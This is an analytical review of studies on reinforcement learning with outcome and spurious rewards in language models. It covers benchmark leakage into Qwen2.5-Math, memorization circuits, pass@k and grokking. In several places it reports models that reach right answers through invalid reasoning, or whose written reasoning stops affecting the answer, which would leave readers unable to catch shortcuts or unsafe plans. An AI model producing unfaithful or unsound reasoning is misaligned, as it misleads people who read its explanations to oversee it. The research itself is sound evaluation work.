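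When shown 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, the rates were 2.0% for Qwen and 1.0% for Llama. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 leaked into Qwen's pretraining data.

A leak alone does not explain a gain, however, because it should raise the score as much before training as after. Something must have kept the model from giving memorized answers at first, possibly the default prompt that produced the low starting score. With the last fifth of each question missing and no chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 63.8% of MATH-500 correctly, 14 points more than Shao and colleagues measured with complete questions and the default prompt. The scoring differed, since the test with cut-off questions accepts any continuation that contains the right answer. Still, the two objections clearly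 overlap, because the default prompt kept the model from giving some of the answers it had memorized.

The team's own explanation is that the model already gives high probabilities to the correct answers to leaked questions, and clipping strengthens likely tokens, so random rewards bring out those answers once the model has learned the format. Like Shao and colleagues' clipping argument, this does not explain why likely tokens should become even more likely.

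### Training on newly generated sums

To test a model on questions that cannot have leaked, the team wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems. The problems use the four basic operations on whole numbers from 0 to 100 and on fractions, squares and cubes made from them. The set, called RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps.

Many answers have long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592. A checker that demands an exact match would almost never give a reward, so the team used a graded one:

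r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The correct answer to 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 is 79.637. Rollout B's answer of 79.737 would earn 0.95, rollout C's −33.054 would earn 0, and a rounded answer of 80 would earn 0.82.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps or ten steps and tested it on the other 300 of the same length:

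- With the correct reward, the average reward rose steadily. It ended above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, so training did more than make the model pick its best existing answer consistently.
- With coin-toss rewards, and with rewards for matching the model's own most frequent wrong answer, training was unstable. Any improvement was small and faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten.
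- With the inverted reward, which is one minus the correct reward, performance collapsed quickly.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed the best of its 16 initial attempts even with correct rewards, and spurious rewards pushed it below its starting level. The team concludes that spurious rewards produce no gains without the leak, and that Qwen's mathematical strength cannot be the cause of the gains.

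This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because moving from MATH-500 to RandomCalculation changed more than the leak. The task changed from competition problems to long calculations, where writing Python and guessing its output is a bad habit instead of a useful one. The reward changed from 1 or 0 to a graded scale that gives partial credit for close estimates. If the gain came from the model's habits, we would also expect random rewards to help on MATH-500 and not on these calculations.

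A fairer comparison would use competition questions from before and after the model's release. The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams come close to this. Spurious rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much less on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, some of which it could complete from memory. This supports leakage as an explanation, but the exams have few questions and may differ in difficulty.

The team also measured how much the wording of the model's responses overlapped before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1. On MATH-500 the overlap was 0.60 with random rewards and 0.56 with correct ones, while on the five-step sums it was 0.25 and 0.23. They read the high overlap on MATH-500 as a sign that the model was reciting from memory. This evidence is weak, because standard solutions to familiar problem types would overlap too, and a response full of intermediate decimals changes its wording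 whenever one digit changes.

### Layers 18 to 20

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* tries to locate the memory inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing a feed-forward block, a small network that researchers often describe as a store of facts. The paper compares the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards.

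They first looked at perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as unsure of each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. During training on wrong answers, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the whole text, including the question, rose. For Llama and OLMo, both values rose. On LiveMathBench, perplexity stayed high. The team takes this contrast as a sign that the model was getting better at producing stored answers but worse at modelling language.

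They then copied the internal activations of the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked how many correct answers this restored. Copying from the feed-forward blocks worked much better than copying from the attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. The effect stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. From this and other measurements, they infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to the trigger.

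To check this, they put the untrained weights back into the feed-forward blocks of layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy on the questions they had classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath, while accuracy on those classed as stable hardly changed.

The argument depends on the team counting a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a model can also start getting a question right because it now finishes its response, puts the answer in the box or stops repeating itself, so counting every such question as leaked assumes the conclusion. The team did test this group with cut-off questions, and the trained model did better than the original model on MATH-500 but not on LiveMathBench.

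The team chose MinervaMath and MATH-500 because they had the largest gains under spurious rewards, and treated both as contaminated. But in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the 272 MinervaMath questions, and Llama completed none. With so little sign of a leak, the large gain on MinervaMath is evidence for some other cause, such as the answer format.

The untrained model scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, although the team had selected them because that model got them wrong. Either the second measurement was more favourable to the model, or many of the first failures were bad luck. In both cases, the untrained model could already solve most of these questions, so the low starting score again accounts for part of the gain.

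Layers 18 to 22 also explain less of the gain than the claim of a dedicated memory circuit suggests. When the team kept the trained weights only in those layers and reset all the others, accuracy on the MinervaMath group was 46%, below the untrained model's 50% and the trained model's 88%. Most of the gain must therefore depend on changes in other layers.

A more careful test used a probe, a simple classifier that uses layer 19 to estimate whether the model is about to recall a leaked answer. Whenever the probe fired, the team damped the 50 most relevant neurons. The probe fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the model got 19 of the 128 wrong again. The probe never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The 19 questions account for 3.8 percentage points on MATH-500, a reasonable estimate of this circuit's contribution, though damping may not block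 recall completely.

### Which results survive a leak

The leak most affects claims about Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. Gupta and Joshi consider all of that model's results on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 to be in doubt. This includes the gains from correct rewards, because correct rewards can also teach a model to recall memorized answers.

A leaked test cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, random rewards raised the scores of some copies of OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* itself reports a small improvement on LiveMathBench, which it attributes to better formatting. The improvement came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when they change the numbers in familiar questions. Memorized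 answers would not help with the changed questions, so the model must have learned at least a method for that type of problem.

The leak also has little effect on the flip experiments on programming problems or on Egashira and colleagues' results on rewarded keywords, which used freshly generated sums. Possible leaks of training questions matter less for these experiments than a leak of the test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that none of its training sets appear among the published sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data, but this doesn't show whether MATH-500 was among them.

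### Controls for a credible result

Four controls would separate a real improvement from these artefacts. Gupta and Joshi recommend most of them in a reporting protocol for such studies.

Researchers should tune the baseline's prompt by trying several on the untrained model, with and without the chat template and with worked examples, and choosing the one that scores best on questions outside the test. They should then score the untrained and trained models with that prompt, the same temperature and the same length limit. Reporting how many responses contain no readable answer would show directly how much of a gain comes from better answer formatting.

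A run with random rewards has the same questions and number of updates as the real run, so it shows what training does without information about correctness. Gupta and Joshi also ask for a format-only run, which is the better control when the model starts out bad at the required layout. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, such a run gained almost nothing, so the 4.7-point gain from the answer key is much easier to interpret than the larger gains in most papers.

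Experiments on these rewards need several model families, with several seeds each. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Many of their findings may be right, but with nearly everything tested on one family, researchers cannot tell whether a result comes from reinforcement learning or from Qwen's pretraining data. OLMo is a useful addition because its developers publish the training data, so researchers can search it for the test questions instead of inferring a leak from the model's behaviour.

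The test with cut-off questions is an easy way to check an older set, but questions newer than the model avoid the doubt altogether. It is hard to find enough of them. If two models each solve about half of a test, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 13 points with 30 questions. Reducing it to 2.5 points, enough to detect a difference of 5, takes about 800 questions. Giving both models the same questions reduces these numbers somewhat. Problems can be generated in any quantity, but so far generated problems mostly test arithmetic, and results on arithmetic may not carry over to competition mathematics.

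## Does rewarding correct answers teach sound reasoning or a style of reasoning?

A common conclusion from the experiments on broken rewards is that training on correct answers mostly gives a model a style of reasoning. It combines three claims:

1. Some gains need no information about which answers are correct.
2. Gains from true rewards are therefore of the same kind.
3. Training on outcomes teaches a model nothing new.

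The runs with random rewards support the claim that some gains don't require the reward to carry information about correctness, although low starting scores inflated many of those gains. The other two claims need separate evidence.

### Equal scores can have different causes

Suppose an untrained model gets 50 of 100 test questions right. It works out the answers to another 20 but leaves the answer box empty, and the remaining 30 are too hard for it. One training run teaches the model only to fill the box, which raises its score to 70. Another run teaches it a method that solves 20 of the hard questions but does nothing about the empty boxes, which also raises its score to 70. A checker that also accepts answers outside the box would give 70 to both the untrained model and the model that learned to fill the box, but 90 to the model that learned the method.

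Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on MATH-500 were only 7.7 points apart after training with coin-toss rewards and with true rewards. But the coin-toss gain came mostly from the model switching to Python, while training with true rewards reduced its use of code. On newly generated sums, only the true reward gave steady gains.

Some of the gain from rewarding correct answers surely has the same source as the gain from random rewards, because a model rewarded for correct answers also learns to finish its responses and put its final answer in the box. The size of that shared part depends on the model and the test.

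Training can also make a model's rare correct solutions common, which is neither a change of style nor a new ability. Suppose a model solves a question in one attempt out of fifty before training and in most attempts afterward. The model could already produce the solution, but the reward had to distinguish the one correct response from the 49 wrong ones, which a random reward cannot do. A model can, however, learn stylistic habits, such as opening with "first," or stopping before the length limit, from rewards that never check an answer.

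### What Lv and colleagues concluded

Lv and colleagues state their conclusion more cautiously than others usually do. They claim that models need little new knowledge during reinforcement learning, not that models gain none. They also limit their claim about robustness to noise to models that learned to reason well in pretraining, and set aside weaker ones such as Llama-3.1-8B because few people would use them in practice.

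The conclusion is less general without the weaker models. A model that can already do most of what a test requires has little left to learn, so the result is weak evidence about models that are new to the material. The phrase-reward run shows only that one model could reach about 70% on MATH-500 without an answer check, not how the same model reached 76% with clean rewards.

### Examples with the right habits and wrong answers

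Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues asked why some models gain much more than others from the same training in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO with a reward for correct solutions, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

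The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four habits in the responses:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that fails
- subgoal setting, or breaking a problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen showed all four habits much more often than Llama before any training. To test whether the habits caused the difference in performance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. After this, Llama did as well as Qwen or better, even when every example solution had a wrong answer. Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at about 30 to 35%, so longer responses alone did not help.

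The researchers also picked out mathematical web pages rich in the four habits, rewrote them as questions with worked answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text. Llama then improved as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. Pretraining on the same amount of mathematical text with few of the habits made little difference.

These results are the best evidence that habits matter more than correct examples. The reward for correct answers may still have mattered, because the wrong examples came before the reinforcement learning, which checked every answer. When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning with this reward strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. A run with the same examples and a random reward would show whether the habits were enough on their own.

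A wrong Countdown solution can also contain a lot of sound reasoning. A response may correctly calculate 30 + 4 = 34, note that this is too high, try something else and still miss the target. Gandhi and colleagues therefore showed that the examples did not need correct final answers, but not that the examples did not need sound reasoning.

### What the untrained model can do in 256 attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after outcome training. They tested mostly Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

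The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the untrained models overtook them on every mathematics test when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one run, the share of training questions answered correctly in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share answered correctly at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

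Using many attempts also makes the measurement of the untrained models less sensitive to formatting errors. Yue and colleagues gave these models no worked examples, and their responses were often badly formatted. But a model that puts its answer in the required box only one time in ten will still do so in some of 256 responses. Better formatting may therefore explain part of a gain in pass@1, while having much less effect on pass@256.

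With that many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. The team therefore read the responses to the hardest questions each model had solved, those with an average accuracy below 5%. On the school word problems of GSM8K, the untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the untrained model had at least one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. So the untrained models could clearly reason their way to most of these answers. The counts do not show what share of all correct answers came from sound reasoning, because a question needed only one sound solution to be counted.

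Two further tests support the idea that training made the model favor solutions it could already produce. The untrained model had solved almost all of the AIME questions that the trained model solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, though the team checked this on only two questions. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outperformed its untrained version at every number of attempts.

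The table shows why outcome training might lose rare solutions. It gives the chance of at least one correct rollout in a group of eight and in 256 attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% |

If the model solves a question 1% of the time, 256 attempts will usually find a solution, but a training group of eight will usually contain none. GRPO gets no training signal from that group, while its updates on easier questions make the model's responses less varied, so the rare solution may disappear. Yue and colleagues found that lower variety explains only part of the loss, because sampling the trained model more randomly did not bring it back to the untrained model's level.

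These results support the claim that outcome training adds little new ability, at least for the methods tested, but not the claim that it teaches a style of reasoning, because making correct solutions more frequent requires a reward that distinguishes them from incorrect ones. Pass@k also does not always drop, since Zhu and Kang saw it rise throughout when they trained on correct answer keys.

### A 2026 reply that adds a teacher

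In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on five models and tried to improve on it. In each of three rounds, they give the model 256 attempts at every training question and pick ten questions it rarely solves and ten it just fails to solve. A stronger model writes solutions to these twenty, the smaller model learns from them, and ordinary GRPO follows.

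The table shows the change in pass@256 from the untrained model, in percentage points, averaged over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The averages per model are calculated from the team's results.

| Model | Outcome training only | With teacher solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −14.9 | +7.0 |
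| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Average | −0.5 | +9.8 |

The average of −0.5 for outcome training agrees with Yue and colleagues, but it combines a large gain for Qwen3-8B with a large loss for Llama. For Qwen3-8B, plain outcome training beat the version with a teacher on two of the three tests. Outcome training seems to widen or narrow what a model can solve depending on the model.

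With the teacher, the models could solve 226 of the 538 test questions that the untrained models had failed, counted across all five models, but could no longer solve 38 others that they had been able to solve before. The teacher's solutions came from outside the model, so the result shows that outcome training can build on a few new examples, but not whether it could have found them itself. The main comparison also doesn't include a model that learned from the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the solutions and the reinforcement learning each contributed.

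The starting scores are suspiciously low. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 9.2% of MATH-500 in one attempt here and 36.8% in Shao and colleagues' test, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% here and 41.6% there. On some of the questions that became solvable, the model may previously have run out of space or written an unreadable answer. A higher pass@256 does not prove a new ability either. If a model's chance of solving a question rises from 0.1% to 1% per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts rises from 23% to 92%.

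### A puzzle that no attempt solved

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that outcome training can teach something new. Its authors looked for problems that a model could not solve even in many attempts. One set comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have appeared in pretraining. In the HAS puzzles, a program has to accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

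Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. If it had succeeded even 0.03% of the time, those 12,800 attempts would very probably have included a success. The researchers then trained it on 742 other puzzles with three kinds of reward:

- A pass/fail reward gave 1 only if the program passed every test. No rollout ever passed, so the model did not improve.
- A partial reward gave the share of tests that the program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stopped, with almost no complete solutions.
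- A staged reward started with the partial reward and then switched to pass/fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

The researchers call the sudden rise grokking, meaning abrupt success after a long period without progress. Both rewards in the staged run depend only on the finished program, so this is still outcome training, though with partial credit at the start.

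A change of style can't explain a rise from zero to 100% on tasks that require exact programs in an unfamiliar language. Random rewards would also be very unlikely to produce that rise, since a program has to pass every test and the untrained model never wrote one that did. It is less clear how much of the skill was new. The prompt explained the language, and the model had probably seen the general technique of searching a sequence for a pattern in ordinary programming. Practice on related puzzles about colour patterns led to success on HAS, while practice on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers did not. The model may have learned to combine skills it already had in a way it had never managed before.

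On a harder group of puzzles called PREPEND, the partial reward rose only slightly and the model never wrote a complete solution.

The researchers tested how far such training carries over by having the same model write programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained it with a pass/fail reward on six kinds of basic problem. It then solved 70–85% of new problems of that difficulty, 50–75% of slightly harder ones, and fewer than 10% of hard ones. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, up from almost none before training. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different approach, such as finding starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever.

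### Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

None of these scores measures whether the reasoning a model writes affects its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured both this and whether a reader could reach the answer from the reasoning.

For the effect on the answer, they cut off the reasoning at each token in turn and made the model answer at once. At each cut they recorded how probable the model found the answer it had given after its full reasoning. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) compares these probabilities with the final one:

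CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, pₖ is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 at the end of the reasoning. If the probability is 0.1 throughout the first half and 0.9 throughout the second, the divergence is 0.53 bits in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.27. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is zero, because the model would have given the same answer without reasoning.

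The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could reach the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Reasoning that only announces a plan scores badly, because the plan alone does not lead to an answer. The results were almost the same with GPT-4.1-mini.

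Because of how CIR is calculated, it will be low when a model finds the answer in the first tenth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it, even though that first tenth was essential. A low value therefore shows that most of the text did not affect the answer, but some of it may still have been necessary.

### When accuracy rises and the reasoning gets worse

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time, with a reward based only on the answer. The puzzles included matrix operations, small Sudokus, ciphers and geometry. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, and SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks.

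On many puzzles, the written reasoning no longer worked through the problem. For the small Sudokus, the trained model restated the rules, said it would work out the missing numbers and then gave an answer. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on another number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

The researchers then trained the model on the same tasks with a prompt that told it to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned finished 5.3 points behind the one that answered directly. On the other tasks, it finished 18 points ahead.

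This result also weakens the idea that outcome training teaches a style of reasoning. A model that writes no reasoning cannot improve by acquiring a style of it, so its gains must come from something else, such as learning to calculate the answer internally, finding a shortcut or following the answer format.

The quality of the reasoning before training correlated with its quality afterwards, at 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that a model's initial behaviors affect what it gains from reinforcement learning.

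Yu and colleagues found two ways to improve the reasoning. One was to fine-tune the model on a few worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. On eight puzzles where both measures had been close to zero, 64 solutions raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with larger sets of solutions. The other was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which improved both measures and left accuracy about the same.

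A higher CIR does not guarantee sound reasoning. In one example, the model had to count the swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with CIR in the reward, it wrote two lists of apparently invented three-digit numbers and concluded that the answer was 557.

### A right answer from wrong geometry

On the hardest level of the MATH problems, Yu and colleagues found that the same outcome training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. They conclude that the decline on other tasks is not inevitable, and that outcome training can improve reasoning when a task requires it. The result comes from one data set, and part of the rise in accuracy could again come from better formatting.

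Their own example shows that the reasoning can still be wrong. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). Both diagonals have length 3, so the area is 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5.

The trained model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which has a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, so its area is also 4.5. Along the way, the model derived the contradiction 0 = 3 and continued. An outcome reward gives this response a 1. The response could also score well on CIR and SR, since its faulty steps lead a reader to 4.5.

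Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, studied how rewards treat lucky guesses. They collected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses to mathematics and programming questions. Human raters scored the validity of the steps, helped by programs that checked the arithmetic and ran the code. The outcome reward was, by definition, the same for lucky guesses as for sound solutions.

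The more informative test used two process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps. Their scores also matched the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. They rated lucky guesses about as highly as sound solutions, and sound reasoning with a mistake at the end almost as low as responses that were wrong throughout. So a developer cannot assume that adding such a model to the reward will fix the problem. Wang and colleagues propose their own method, so they have an interest in showing that existing ones fall short.

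### Do "wait" and "let me check" mean that the model is checking?

The evidence suggests that phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" don't reliably show whether a model is checking its work. A model may use them without checking, or check without using them.

A model can check its attempts without commenting on them. Early in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model commented on its attempts at Countdown, noting for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later it tried one combination after another without comment until one worked. Counting verification phrases would suggest that the model had stopped checking, although it was still rejecting combinations that missed the target.

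The phrases can also appear without helping. Egashira and colleagues found that untrained OLMo3-7B responses containing "let me verify" were correct less often than average. The checks may still have helped, because a model may be more likely to write the phrase when a calculation has gone badly. The model that Lv and colleagues trained on phrases alone kept going back over its work after it had found the right answer.

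Responses can improve in content without improving in wording. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, adding CIR or SR to the reward produced responses with more concrete steps and more calculations than fine-tuning on worked solutions did, but with less varied reasoning language.

The habit of reflecting can also come from pretraining. Yue and colleagues sampled 2,048 responses to each of the hardest AIME 2024 questions from a pretrained model that had no reward training. The correct responses they selected tended to be long and to include reflection on earlier steps. If a model reflects in this way after reward training, the training may only have made the habit more common.

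Putting an error into the working just before "let me check" and letting the model continue tests whether the phrase goes with real checking. If it does, the model should correct the error more often with the phrase than without it. Cutting the response off before a check and seeing whether the answer changes is a poor test, because a successful check of a correct answer leaves it unchanged.

### How far the evidence reaches

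Most of the models trained in these studies have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues tested some with 32 billion, but most of the detailed analysis uses smaller models. The results may not hold for much larger models, which know more before reinforcement learning starts.

The training runs were also short. Lv and colleagues show 150 steps of their mathematics runs, Gandhi and colleagues trained for 250, and Shao and colleagues for 300. Yu and colleagues used 20,000 examples, which is about 156 steps if the model saw each once. Sun and colleagues' model produced almost no complete solutions for about 450 steps before it learned the puzzle. If they had stopped after 300, they would have concluded that the training did not work. Short runs are therefore weak evidence that outcome training cannot teach anything new. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods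 and leave open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its untrained version can do.

Nearly all the tasks are mathematics, puzzles or short coding problems, because an outcome reward needs an answer that a program can check. Results on these tasks may not carry over to legal or medical questions, where a plausible argument for a wrong conclusion is harder to detect.

### Using outcome scores as evidence

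A high score on a test with checked answers shows that a model often reaches correct answers to similar questions. That may be enough for some users, such as those who can check each answer independently. Someone who relies on the reasoning also needs evidence that it is sound. For example, a teacher who hands out the model's solution to the area problem would be teaching incorrect geometry, even though the final answer is correct.

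The simplest additional check is to read a random sample of correct responses and count how many are sound. If all 50 responses in a sample are sound, the share of unsound ones is probably below 6%. The sample needs to include hard questions as well as easy ones, since lucky answers should make up a larger share of correct responses where the model rarely succeeds.

Comparing the model with one trained to answer directly shows whether writing out the reasoning improves the answers. If both score the same, the reasoning may still be correct, but a reader can't assume that it explains how the model reached its answer. This matters most to people who read a model's reasoning to find out why it did something, such as to catch a shortcut or an unsafe plan. On many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles, they would have learned almost nothing from the text, even though accuracy had improved.
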